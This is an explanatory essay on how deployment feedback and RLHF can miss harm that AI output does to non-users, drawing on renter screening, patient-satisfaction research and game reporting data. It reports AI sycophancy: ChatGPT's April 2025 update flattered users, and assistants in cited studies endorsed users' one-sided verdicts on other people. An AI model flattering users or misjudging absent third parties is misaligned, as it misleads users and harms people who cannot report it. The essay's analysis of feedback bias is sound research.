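# Why satisfied users rarely report harms to others, and what that does to deployment feedback

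## What deployment feedback is and whose harm it can miss

Deployment feedback is everything a developer learns from an AI system once people are using it, including their ratings, complaints, survey answers and behaviour, such as returning the next day or leaving for good. Developers use it to find faults, choose between versions of the system and, in some cases, train the next version. Nearly all of it comes from users, but the system's output often affects other people too. There are reasons to think that people who are pleased with a service seldom report what it does to others.

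In a hypothetical case, a letting agent, who finds tenants for landlords, pastes each application into an assistant that runs on a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) and asks which applicants look reliable. The assistant ranks them and gives a short explanation for each. Work that used to fill her day now takes half an hour, the tenants she picks pay their rent, and she is delighted. One applicant is a self-employed decorator who earns enough for the flat. He has no payslips, but the bank statements in his file show his income. The assistant puts him near the bottom with the remark "income not verified", and the agent emails him to say that the flat has gone to someone else. He never learns that she used an assistant or that it misread his file.

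Real renters are in much the same position. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 renters and 400 landlords in California. Almost two-thirds of the landlords had received screening reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. When asked which company had screened them, 3% of renters named a screening company and 76% named their landlord or property manager. TechEquity campaigns for tighter rules on these tools, and the answers are self-reported, but neither fact seems likely to explain so large a gap. Australia had 57 rental technology products on the market in early 2025. The University of Sydney's *Algorithms now assess rental applications* (2026) describes landlords and agents as the main users there, while "renters bear the risks". Sophia Maalsen, who led the research, warns that applicants may not know that software is vetting them and so cannot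 correct its errors. These are largely dedicated screening products rather than general assistants, but here too the software affects renters who are not its users.

### Users, third parties and minority users

The user, in this case the agent, operates the system and receives its output. A third party, in this case the decorator, is someone affected by the output who did not ask for it and usually never sees it. Researchers draw this line in slightly different places. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "non-interacting stakeholders", which includes whole communities and society at large. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, uses "non-user" for a person who does not operate the assistant but is drawn in because it processes information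 about them, senses a space they share, or involves them through its outputs and actions. The review attributes part of the problem to a "single-user assumption", under which developers organise an assistant's information and authority around one primary person and the standard chat format has one slot for human input. The decorator therefore appears in the chat only as part of what the agent writes.

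A minority user operates the system but belongs to a group that it serves worse than it serves most users. For example, a colleague of the agent might write to the assistant in her second language and get muddled summaries back. She has the same feedback buttons as everyone else, but the developer reads averages, in which a small group's bad experience barely shows.

Here, an affected person is a third party or minority user whom the system harms. Harm to others is harm that falls on an affected person rather than on the user whose feedback the developer collects, so whether a harm fits the term depends on whose feedback is being considered. Bad summaries harm the colleague herself, but they are harm to others when the feedback comes from the satisfied majority. A report is a deliberate message to the developer or platform that something went wrong. This includes a thumbs-down, even though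 it gives little detail, but not a subscription cancelled without explanation.

### What developers collect, and from whom

Guidance from Microsoft for designers of AI products divides feedback into explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, and implicit feedback, which the system gathers from what they do. The main signals are these:

| Signal | What the developer gets | Whose view it records |
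|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A vote on a response | The few users who vote |
| Complaint form | A category, often with free text | Users with a grievance who find the form |
| Survey | Answers to set questions | Users whom the developer asks and who reply |
| Retention | Whether people come back | All users, through behaviour alone |
| A/B test | The difference in votes and usage between two versions given to separate groups | The users in each group |
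| Paid ratings | Scores, or choices between responses | Raters, who follow the developer's instructions |

The last row covers raters, whom the developer pays to compare or score outputs for training. Their ratings are not strictly deployment feedback, but the table includes them because they often shape the same models. Raters are also not trying to let a flat, so they lack the agent's reason to be pleased. Whether they consider the decorator depends on their instructions and on what they can see of his situation, which is usually a page of text.

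Users rarely rate an AI's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks in which 372 users of a coding assistant named Cider Chat went through about 36,000 conversation turns and voted on roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of a Meta chatbot's messages received a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Since users give no feedback on nearly all responses, good or bad, the claim here has to be that they report harm to others even less often than harm to themselves.

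Some products give users no clear way to report harm to other people. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative features and found no feedback mechanism in 8 of them. Many of the others had lightly adapted a general satisfaction or bug form. The preset options always covered the quality of the output, such as its accuracy or tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some products kept those options below the top level of the menu. The researchers also tested a prototype form with 13 eBay users. Some of those asked to imagine a serious problem skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for another way to report it, because they saw the buttons as only a vote. Even a user who wants to report harm to somebody else may therefore give up because there is no suitable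 form.

Retention data avoids the problem of scarcity, since every user either returns or does not. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful. Han and colleagues found that retention was correlated with votes. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. That is reassuring if the question is whether users are satisfied, but it doesn't show whether the decorator was harmed. The agent's vote, survey answers and daily return all come from one person, so their agreement is not independent evidence about anyone else.

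### How ratings become training

Many developers also train on ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The developer starts with a language model already trained on a very large body of text. Raters compare responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts human ratings. In the commonly used Bradley–Terry formula, if the reward model gives response A the score a and response B the score b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Sharma, McCain and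 colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still has a central role, although developers now add much else, including synthetic data that they generate from written specifications of good behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that the method commonly reduces feedback to one number and does not separately represent people with different aims.

### The argument

The case against relying on users' approval has four premises.

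1. Some outputs harm others in ways that the user could notice.
2. A user who is pleased with the system is less likely to report such harm.
3. Affected people can seldom report it themselves.
4. Developers judge and train their systems largely on what users signal.

From these, two conclusions are supposed to follow: that deployment feedback understates harm to others, and that training on it can increase that harm.

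The best count of harm to third parties in general comes from Li and colleagues, who reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI and found that most of them harmed people who had not interacted with the system. The count includes only incidents that became public, and sensational ones such as deepfakes are probably overrepresented. The researchers identified malicious use in 198 of the incidents, where the user meant to do harm and would be unlikely to report it. They also cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of every kind, in which the great majority of harm fell on the person using the system. They attribute the difference to generative AI itself. Neither count records how often an honest user could have noticed the harm, and the first premise depends on that. An honest user could have noticed it in the decorator's case because his bank statements were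 in the file.

The second premise is a claim about psychology, and most of the evidence for it comes from outside AI. Sharma and colleagues provide related evidence from AI use. They classified more than half a million interactions that users of the assistant Claude had rated, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Those conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The distorted value judgements often included verdicts on other people, such as the assistant calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's account. But the study measured risk to the user, not the partner, and users chose whether to leave ratings, so it shows only that approval can accompany a bad outcome.

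The premise that affected people seldom report harm is easiest to accept for third parties. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are inside a product that the decorator has never opened. Li and colleagues observe that people in his position often have to rely on slow, indirect remedies such as lawsuits. Reporting channels for non-users do exist, but people have to know about both the harm and the system behind it before they can use one. The premise is weaker for minority users, who can report harm but are outnumbered.

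There is more disagreement about how far developers depend on users' signals. The clearest example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, or excessively agreeable and flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI released it "due to the positive signals from the users", then withdrew it within days. It later said it had changed how it uses feedback.

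Yet the same account lists safety evaluations and expert testing alongside users' votes, and Meta's researchers kept separate reward models for helpfulness and safety when they trained on heart reactions. So "largely" in the fourth premise is too strong if it means that nothing else counts. But the other checks fill the gap only if they cover the kind of harm that users leave out. OpenAI said that the safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. The letting agent is not malicious, so her assistant could pass every such test and still turn the decorator away.

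The first three premises are enough for feedback to understate harm to others, but for training to increase that harm, the harmful output must also please the user more than the alternative does. If the agent would be equally happy with a ranking that treated the decorator fairly, training on her approval leaves his chances roughly unchanged. If she prefers a quick, confident ranking to one that comes with a request to go back and check his bank statements, training pushes the model towards the quick one. Han and colleagues saw something similar. Their reward model sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, since users rarely like refusals, and in general higher scores for love went with lower scores for safety.

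### Three kinds of silence

The agent might have failed to report the mistake for any of three reasons. She may not have noticed it, because she read the ranking and never opened the decorator's file. She may have seen the bank statements and noticed the mistake, but decided it hardly mattered because self-employed tenants are a risk anyway or because the assistant has always been right for her. Or she may have thought the rejection wrong but withheld the report out of gratitude for the hours the assistant has saved her, fear of losing it, or attachment to the firm that makes it. A user who tries to report and finds no form is a different case, which a better way to report would fix.

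In all three cases, the developer sees a thumbs-up or no vote, and a user who returns the next morning. The causes need different treatment, however. Asking the agent directly may reveal what she withheld, and perhaps make her reconsider what she discounted, but it cannot reveal what she never saw.

Some evidence suggests that noticing a harm makes a large difference to users' ratings, at least when the harm is their own. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs still had above-average approval. Approval was far below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. They could see what had happened to them, whereas the agent would have to open a stranger's file to find out and has little reason to look now that the flat has a tenant.

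## Gratitude and reliance: what satisfied patients and clinicians leave unsaid

A letting agent who notices her assistant's mistake may keep quiet because she is grateful for the help or afraid of losing it. Much of the evidence on both motives comes from research on patients, because health services have long surveyed the people they treat and many countries now require these surveys. Like the agent, a patient has received something valuable from a service she will probably need again. But a medical mistake usually hurts the patient herself, whereas the assistant's mistake hurt a stranger.

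Gratitude is the feeling of having received something good, which makes criticism seem like a poor response. Reliance is dependence on a service that would be hard to do without. Either of these, among several other things, can lead people to give a high score even when they know that something went wrong.

Some patients overstate their satisfaction out of politeness, giving the answer they think will please whoever is asking. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, and it should shrink when nobody the patient knows will see the answer. Others overstate it through acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes. Asking the reversed question as well exposes this habit, since an acquiescent patient will agree both that the staff were kind and that they were unkind.

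Low expectations work differently, because the high scores they produce are sincere. *A move toward patient dissatisfaction?* (Pedersen, Vaag and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of satisfaction research, cites a study of women who had recently given birth, whose satisfaction depended on whether the things they had feared came true. A woman who dreaded an emergency operation and instead had a long, badly managed labour might be pleased, and asking her again in private would get the same answer.

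Gratitude and reliance should also respond to different remedies. A promise of anonymity ought to help a patient who fears worse treatment. It does less for one who thinks it unfair to criticise people who saved her life, because she would still know she had criticised them. A second hospital nearby would weaken reliance but not gratitude. Survey data seldom separate the two this clearly, because either can lead a patient to give the same nine out of ten.

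### Who sends the form back

*Patient satisfaction and survey response in 717 hospital surveys in Switzerland* (Perneger, Peytremann-Bridevaux and Combescure, 2020) covers five years of surveys from 164 hospitals. The survey firms wrote only once to about 351,000 discharged patients, and 166,000 (47%) replied. Patients answered five questions, such as whether staff had treated them with respect, on a scale from 0 to 10. More than half gave the maximum on each question.

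Surveys with higher average scores also had higher response rates, with a correlation of 0.61 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The obvious explanation is that satisfied patients are more likely to reply. Nobody knows how satisfied the patients who didn't reply were, so the researchers worked backwards from the replies.

Suppose a patient whose satisfaction is s replies with probability p(s). If a survey received n(s) replies at that score, about n(s)/p(s) patients with that score must have received the form. For example, if the reply probability at a score of 8 is 0.4, four replies imply about ten patients. Adding these estimates over all the scores gives a total for the survey, which the researchers could compare with the number of forms actually sent. They chose the curve p that made the squared differences between these two numbers as small as possible across all 717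 surveys.

The best-fitting curve of reply rate against satisfaction was J-shaped. Patients who would have scored the hospital between 3 and 7 had roughly a 20% chance of replying. The chance rose steeply to about 70% for the most satisfied and only slightly for the least satisfied. This pattern can greatly inflate a hospital's average score. If half of its patients would give it 10 and the other half 6, the true average is 8. With reply rates of 70% and 20%, the average among those who reply is about 9.1.

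By this estimate, every hospital's score was too high, and the worst hospitals' scores were inflated most. Perneger and colleagues warn that this could make the worst hospitals complacent. The inflation barely affected rankings, because the correlation between the corrected and observed averages was 0.98. A hospital could therefore still use the survey to compare itself with other hospitals, but not to learn how many of its patients were unhappy.

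The researchers think that gratitude explains the steep part of the curve, but their data cannot confirm it. Agreeable people may both give high marks and return forms, but this would explain the curve only if hospitals differed in how many agreeable patients they treat, which seems unlikely. More troublingly, a postal survey may not reach people on the margins of society, such as undocumented migrants or patients with drug habits. The typical hospital was not designed with these minority users in mind, and their absence would raise the average even if no patient felt grateful.

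The correlation disappeared among the five university hospitals (r = −0.06). Five hospitals are too few to show why, but the method assumes that a single curve fits every hospital, including those five.

If gratitude is the explanation, it makes patients more willing to return the survey, and those who do so out of gratitude give top scores. Something similar could happen with AI feedback, since few users ever vote on a response and the pleased ones may be the most likely to do so. Survey scores can only show that praise is overrepresented, so finding out what it leaves out requires talking to patients.

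### How a bad experience becomes a good rating

In *The meaning of patient satisfaction*, Williams, Coyle and Healy (1998) held open-ended interviews with 29 people who used mental health services in the British National Health Service, and went through each person's answers to a standard satisfaction questionnaire. Many of the answers that expressed satisfaction hid bad experiences, which came out in the interviews. People readily described their experiences as positive or negative, but turning an experience into a judgement of the service was a separate and more complicated step.

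*Patient experiences of the urgent cancer referral pathway* describes interviews in which some NHS cancer patients mentioned problems with their care but did not want to complain. One thought the family doctor had probably moved on to the next person and forgotten about an appointment that the referral required. But the patient reasoned that doctors are very busy and that it was as much the patient's own fault, and said, "I'm not going to blame the doctor". Another arrived at 7:30 a.m. and did not go down for the operation until 4 p.m., but insisted that this was an observation and not a complaint. Many assumed that everyone got the same treatment, so they had little idea what to suggest instead.

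These patients are closer to discounting a problem than to hiding it. They remember the event and will describe it to a stranger, but they no longer think anyone should have done better, so they see no reason to give a lower rating.

Burt, Newbould and colleagues (2017) compared ratings with interviews more systematically in *Investigating the meaning of 'good' or 'very good' patient evaluations of care*. They chose practices in England where patients' ratings of doctors' communication were in the bottom quarter nationally, and filmed 50 patients' consultations with 32 family doctors there. Right afterwards, each patient rated the doctor on seven points, such as listening and giving enough time. Within four weeks, the researchers showed each patient the film and asked about each point again. Two other doctors, who had not seen the ratings, then classified the patients' comments as positive,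 neutral or negative.

Even at these practices, nobody ticked "poor" or "very poor" for anything. When patients had ticked "very good", 85% of their comments on that point were positive, so the top rating mostly matched their views. When they had ticked "good", only 42% were positive and 19% were negative. One patient who had ticked either "good" or "very good" said of the doctor, "She wasn't very caring and she wasn't concerned about it at all."

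The 19% figure is rough because it rests on 14 comments, with a confidence interval of 7% to 43%, and just seven of the 50 patients made all the negative comments in the study. Watching themselves on film may also have changed some patients' minds. Still, some patients seem to have used "good" as a mild way to record that something was missing. A product that offers only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down has no equivalent rating, and a user who felt the same way would probably press thumbs-up or nothing.

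For *Doctors' engagements with patient experience surveys in primary and secondary care* (2016), Farrington, Burt and colleagues interviewed 41 doctors who had recently received ratings from their own patients. Some thought the ratings were biased upwards, and one connected this with patients who apologise for taking up the doctor's time. Doctors often found written comments more useful than the numbers. For example, one hospital doctor had asked a new patient about the swelling in her limbs without realising that she was wearing prostheses after a double amputation. She described the incident in the comments and asked doctors to read the notes more carefully, and he said that he now does. So patients do sometimes report a mistake precisely, at least when it happened to them and the form has room for an explanation.

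In their review, Pedersen and colleagues discuss two explanations for why a patient can give a high overall score and still have a specific grievance. Satisfaction and dissatisfaction may be separate states with separate causes, so a patient can be satisfied because she felt respected but annoyed by a long wait. Or they may be opposite ends of one scale, which people apply differently to each part of their care, so a single overall score hides the differences. Pedersen and colleagues leave the question open. In either case, people who give high scores often have more to say. In one study cited in the review, 45% of 976 patients interviewed after leaving hospital suggested improvements.

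None of these studies isolates gratitude, but it is easiest to see in patients who nearly died. *Between violation and competent care* draws on interviews with former intensive care patients who had depended on staff for everything. One complained about staff not understanding the patient's attempts to communicate, then added, "I have absolutely nothing to complain about, nothing at all". Some could even accept having been treated as just a body, because they had survived. The researchers cautiously conclude that gratitude made criticism difficult. That is an interpretation, and the same remarks could come from people who had weighed up their care and honestly thought the bad parts trivial compared with being alive.

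### When the service is hard to replace

The intensive-care patients also could not have managed without the staff, so their gratitude is hard to separate from reliance. *Health service improvement using positive patient feedback*, a review, notes that some patients habitually thank staff because they expect this to ensure that they continue to be treated well.

Fear of reprisals is a clearer sign of reliance. *PReSaFe*, a model of what helps and hinders patients in giving feedback about safety, draws on accounts from people who thought staff might treat them worse if they complained. One had complained about a painful epidural, and the nurse who gave it lost her job. A ward sister who used to get a lift to work with that nurse blamed the patient. The patient kept returning to the same ward and described poor treatment from the sister on several visits. "You just don't complain anymore,"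 the patient said. Other participants did not think reprisals should be a concern.

Some evidence on reliance comes from *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)* (McGrath, El-Vecih et al., 2026), which reports telephone interviews with 337 people in north-west Syria. They had recently attended mental health or psychosocial support sessions, most as clients and a few as carers. The region was at war, its formal health system had collapsed, and earthquakes struck during the study. The average satisfaction score was 27.5 out of 32, even though the interviewers promised that neither the practitioner nor the service would learn who had taken part.

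Of the 46 least satisfied people, 45 said they would come back if they needed help again. A man with obsessive–compulsive disorder explained that the counsellor had taught him deep breathing and given him advice, which was all the counsellor could do, and that he had no other option. But many of the 45 wanted to return because the counsellor had been respectful and listened, even though their main problem remained. Others expected little from any service while they were poor and displaced. Lack of choice therefore explains only part of the result, and the researchers add that politeness and acquiescence may have raised the scores.

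AI developers can misread retention data in the same way, because someone with no good alternative keeps using a product whatever she thinks of it. Most users of an AI assistant have far more choice than a displaced Syrian, and many could switch to a rival the same day. The warning applies better to users whose employer chose the software, or who have rebuilt their working day around it, as the letting agent has.

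A developer reading the Syrian interviews could also make the opposite mistake and take concerns about stigma for complaints about the service. Of the 41 people who said they would not recommend it, 34 gave the stigma of mental illness as the reason. All but two of those 34 were women, some of whom attended in secret and feared that a recommendation would give them away.

The reliance described so far leads people to keep quiet about faults they know of. Psychologists who study system justification, the tendency to defend the arrangements one lives under, have argued that dependence can also change what people believe. On this view, someone who needs an authority is motivated to see it as legitimate, because the alternative is to feel at the mercy of a bad one. Reliance would then lead people to discount problems as well as withhold them, and a promise of anonymity would do little good. The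 patient interviews don't decide between these accounts, because a patient who has persuaded herself that the ward is excellent and one who is afraid to criticize it might both tick "good".

### What people do after serious harm

Ratings are a weak test, because a patient can reasonably give high marks to care that was good on the whole. A better test is what people do when they think poor care has seriously harmed them. Pedersen and colleagues point out that this is hard to measure, because researchers must first find the patients who have grounds to complain, and those who are afraid of complaining may be equally reluctant to talk to researchers.

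A large survey of the general population avoids some of this. *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events* (Hotvedt and Førde, 2013) used a questionnaire sent to nearly 20,000 residents of Tromsø, Norway, aged 30 or over, 66% of whom replied. It asked whether poor examination or treatment of an illness had ever had serious consequences for them. About one in ten respondents said yes, and the survey then asked what they had done about it.

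| Response to the harm | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Considered complaining | 42% | 40% |
| Complained orally | 27% | 28% |
| Complained in writing | 7% | 14% |

Most of these people did not report even considering a complaint. Those who complained usually did so in conversation, so a count of formal complaints would miss them. The figures depend on people's own judgement of what counted as poor care and on memories that might be decades old. Researchers can check such accounts against hospital records, but those have problems too. The figures also don't show why people didn't complain. Some may have been grateful for the rest of their treatment or afraid of losing their doctor, while others may have been too ill or thought a complaint would achieve nothing.

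Some people are also probably less likely to complain than others. In *Why service users do not complain or have 'voice'*, a study of rural primary care in Nepal, only 9% of the service users surveyed had ever complained to the authorities. Many grumbled to their neighbours instead. Local interviewees said that those who did complain tended to be educated and financially secure, while poor people and Dalits, a marginalised caste, seldom did. If the same holds elsewhere, the people a service treats worst may feel least able to complain.

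All of this evidence concerns whether patients report harm to themselves. People who stay silent because reporting takes effort seem even less likely to report harm to a stranger, since they have less reason to fill in a form. Gratitude may not deter them in the same way. A patient who would feel ungrateful complaining about her own long wait might readily complain about how a nurse spoke to the confused man in the next bed, because she would be asking for nothing for herself.

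The Norwegian survey does not rule this out. Of the 253 people who had ever complained in writing to the health services, 29% said that a child, parent or spouse had suffered seriously poor care, but the survey did not record whether their complaints were about that care. In any case, people have reasons to speak up for a spouse that the letting agent does not have for an applicant she has never met.

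### Antibiotics, where others pay

Antibiotic prescribing is closer to the agent's case because part of the harm falls on people other than the patient. Viruses cause the vast majority of acute respiratory infections, and antibiotics do not work on viruses. An unnecessary course still kills susceptible bacteria in the patient's body, which leaves resistant ones more room to multiply. If those spread, the same drug may later fail to work for someone else. So a patient may be pleased with a prescription that didn't help her and slightly harmed others.

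The evidence that patients are more pleased when they get an antibiotic is mixed. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* looked at online visits by American adults with upper respiratory infections. The odds of a five-star rating were higher when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic, but also when the doctor prescribed something else or the visit lasted longer. Patients may therefore have been rewarding doctors for giving them something and spending time with them, which doesn't require an antibiotic.

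Satisfied patients may stay silent about a harm because they don't know which medicine they received, even if gratitude plays no part. In *Point-prevalence survey of outpatient antibiotic prescription at a tertiary medical center*, a survey of hospital outpatients in Sri Lanka, satisfaction was somewhat more common among people who got an antibiotic than among those who got a different medicine. The result was borderline, with an odds ratio of 2.3 and a confidence interval of 1.0 to 5.4. Only 22% of those who received an antibiotic knew that they had. The rest can't have been pleased about getting an antibiotic, and they could hardly have reported a worry about resistance.

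*Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* reports that 95% of outpatients with a cough in several countries were satisfied. Overall, those who received antibiotics were no more satisfied than those who did not. But among patients who had hoped for antibiotics, the odds of being satisfied were about 60% lower for those who went without.

*Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a narrative review, reports lower satisfaction at practices that prescribe few antibiotics and suggests that cautious prescribing may involve a trade-off. It also found that information and reassurance from the clinician were associated with high satisfaction. One compromise is a delayed prescription, which the patient uses only if the illness does not improve. Trials of this approach in *Systematic review of patient-oriented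 interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* had mixed results for patient satisfaction. Two British studies found lower satisfaction, though only one difference was statistically significant, while a New Zealand study leaned towards higher satisfaction and a Spanish one found no significant difference.

Doctors may nonetheless act as if the penalty were large. Some of the doctors Farrington and colleagues interviewed expected that good care, such as refusing antibiotics, could earn them bad feedback. The telemedicine study cites surveys in which doctors gave fear of a poor rating as a reason for overprescribing, and notes that ratings in the United States can affect what doctors and health systems earn. If doctors overestimate the penalty, ratings could increase prescribing even to patients who would have been content with an explanation.

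Doctors may be poor judges of whether patients are satisfied. When nearly everyone is satisfied, a doctor can be right about most patients while having almost no idea which ones are unhappy. In the cough study, doctors' impressions of patient satisfaction matched the patient's own answer 89% of the time. Patients were satisfied in 95% of cases and doctors believed they were in 93%, so two unrelated sets of answers would also agree about 89% of the time (0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07). The study's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.04.

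The antibiotic studies show that a service can sometimes please its user by doing something that harms other people, and that a rating of the visit will record only the user's satisfaction. Conversely, Pedersen and colleagues describe how a clinic that has been overprescribing painkillers and sedatives may see its satisfaction scores fall when it cuts back to the recommended level. The antibiotic studies are much weaker evidence about withheld reports. The person harmed by resistance is unknown and may fall ill years later, whereas the decorator who lost the flat is a named person with a file, so a patient rating a consultation has nobody in particular to speak up for.

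### Clinicians and AI scribes

An AI scribe puts a clinician in much the same position as the letting agent. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. The clinician is the user and saves time on typing. The patient is the third party. If the draft leaves out an allergy or gives the wrong dose and nobody catches it, the next doctor to open the record may act on the mistake.

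Gratitude may not carry over to clinicians who use a software scribe. The review of positive feedback describes gratitude as a response to others who have done something for us, often with a wish to give something back. The intensive-care patients felt it towards nurses, and one spoke of wanting to hug them all. A clinician can be delighted with a scribe without feeling she owes it anything, and criticising software hurts nobody's feelings. But she might feel grateful to people connected with it, such as the manager who fought for the budget or the colleague who runs the pilot, and play down its faults for their sake.

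Reliance does not need a benefactor, so it carries over more easily than gratitude. The patient with the epidural feared what the ward sister would do on her next stay. A clinician has no such reason to fear a scribe, but she might fear that the hospital will suspend it if enough errors come to light, and that she would have to type her own notes again. The longer she has worked without doing so, the worse that prospect looks. But she also signs the note and may have to answer for it, so unlike the letting agent, she has a reason to look for mistakes.

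However, clinicians who find a mistake may still not report it. A clinician who notices that the scribe has left out an allergy will probably type it in and call the next patient. This corrects the record and keeps her patient safe, but the company that makes the scribe receives no report, even though neither gratitude nor fear stopped her from sending one. The scribe may then leave out another patient's allergy in a draft that a more tired colleague signs without reading.

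If a hospital's clinicians are very satisfied with a scribe and report few errors, the scribe may make few errors. Or clinicians may be missing errors, correcting them without telling anyone, or noticing them and deliberately saying nothing. Only the last would be silence from gratitude or reliance, and the research on patients cannot show how common it is among clinicians.

A trial could test whether reliance or gratitude keeps clinicians from reporting a scribe's errors. Researchers would count the errors by comparing the scribe's drafts with recordings of the consultations, use the clinicians' edits to see which errors they had noticed, and calculate what share of those each clinician reported. If reliance matters, the clinicians who would find the scribe hardest to give up should report a smaller share, even when reporting takes a single click. To separate reliance from gratitude, the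 researchers could promise a randomly chosen half of the clinicians that they will keep the scribe for the whole trial, whatever they report. That should reduce their fear of losing it and lead them to report more, but it would give clinicians who kept quiet for a colleague's sake no new reason to report.

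## Loyalty: when group members report and when they do not

Loyalty, an attachment to a group, product or provider that outlasts a single good or bad experience, could make satisfied users either less or more likely to report problems. A loyal user might sooner defend a product than complain about it. But the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that loyal people complain more than others, because they stay when others leave. If that holds for AI, the developer with the most loyal users should hear about the most problems.

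### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm, party or state gets worse. They can exit, for example by switching to a competitor, or use voice, which means complaining, protesting or proposing a change. Exit is often easier, since a customer who leaves does not have to persuade anyone. But it can remove the people whose complaints would have done the most good. On the Nigerian railways, one of Hirschman's examples, the unhappiest customers moved their goods to lorries. The railways could survive on public money without them, and the customers who stayed did not force an improvement.

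Loyalty delays exit. A loyal customer puts up with a decline that would drive others away, and because she means to stay, she has a reason to press for improvement. The firm has a reason to listen, since she might still leave if nothing changes. Suppose 100 users notice that an assistant has become slower, and a fifth of those who stay will complain. If 60 leave, the developer gets eight complaints. If loyalty reduces the number who leave to 20, it gets 16. Complaints double in this example only because more users stay, but Hirschman thought loyalty also made people more willing to complain.

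Hirschman allowed for one kind of silent loyalist, the person who doesn't notice the decline. The letting agent is different because her service hasn't declined. Her assistant ranks applicants as quickly as ever, and its mistake harmed the decorator. Hirschman's argument is about members who are getting less than they used to, so it gives no reason to expect the agent to complain.

This suggests that the two views could be reconciled if loyal people speak up about their own losses but stay quiet about harm to outsiders. Hirschman's reasoning doesn't guarantee that they stay quiet about outsiders. Loyal people sometimes object strongly to what their own side does to others, and he discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the American government, where colleagues heard their objections and discounted them. Evidence is needed to show whether such people are typical.

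### Ten million reports from an online game

Some of the most extensive evidence on who reports whom comes from League of Legends, an online game in which two teams, usually of five, fight for 30 to 40 minutes. Players can join with friends, but otherwise the game matches them with strangers of similar skill. After a match, any player can report any other player in it for offences such as abusive language or deliberately helping the other side. Once a player had collected a few hundred reports, the game's developer, Riot Games, sent up to five of the reported matches to a "Tribunal" of experienced players, who voted to punish or pardon the player.

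Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015), in *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, analysed 10.9 million reports from 6.0 million matches in the Tribunal's records for North America, Western Europe and South Korea. The average was 1.8 reports per match, and the median was one. Most offences are visible to all nine other players, so the researchers concluded that few witnesses report. But only four people see abuse typed into a team's private chat, and 1.8 reports would be a fairly high rate for those matches. However, every accused player had already attracted hundreds of reports, and the data exclude matches in which nobody reported, so the average overstates how often people report.

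To test whether players protect their own side, Kwak and colleagues looked at offensive player names, which they chose because such names hurt both teams equally. In 16,339 matches only teammates reported the name, and in 23,966 only opponents did. For every other offence, reports from teammates were more common. The researchers take the result for names as evidence of in-group favouritism, the tendency to go easier on members of one's own group.

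The raw counts make the favouritism look larger than it probably was. A player on a team of five has four teammates and five opponents, so if everyone were equally likely to report, there would be about 1.25 opponent-only matches for each teammate-only match. The actual ratio was 1.47, which makes each teammate roughly 15% less likely to report than each opponent, compared with the 32% shortfall in the raw counts. A small gap is unsurprising between strangers who will part in half an hour, and it hardly amounts to loyalty in the sense used here. Friends might protect each other more, but the researchers could not tell which players were friends.

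Players did report teammates who cost them the match. In Western Europe, reports of assisting the enemy came only from teammates in about 200,000 matches, only from opponents in 12,106, and from both in 44,927. Opponents reported the player in about 22% of these matches, although they could see what was happening. They had benefited from it, which is a reason to keep quiet even without any loyalty.

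Teammates' complaints after a loss seem to have been at least as well founded as those after a win. Players accused of assisting the enemy or of deliberately dying were on the winning side less than 15% of the time. Because people who have just lost look for someone to blame, Kwak and colleagues expected the Tribunal to pardon more of the accused from losing teams, but it pardoned fewer.

The regional results are weaker evidence that strong group feeling directs complaints towards harm to the group. When a player threw the game, teammates in Korea filed more reports per match than teammates in North America (1.75 against 1.48), and Korean reviewers pardoned a larger share of abusive language. The researchers link both findings to a culture that puts the group's success first. But Western Europe, which they class as individualist, had 1.71 reports per match, almost the same as Korea, so something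 other than collectivism must explain much of the difference.

For anyone designing a feedback system, the most useful result is that opponents who benefited from a player's misconduct reported it more often when someone had apparently asked them to. Kwak and colleagues checked whether the word "report" had appeared in the chat that both teams could read, which usually meant that someone had asked the other side to report the offender. When it had, the odds that an opponent filed a report were 16.37 times higher. This figure compares odds, not probabilities. If opponents reported in 10% of matches without a request, for example, they would have reported in about 65% of matches with one.

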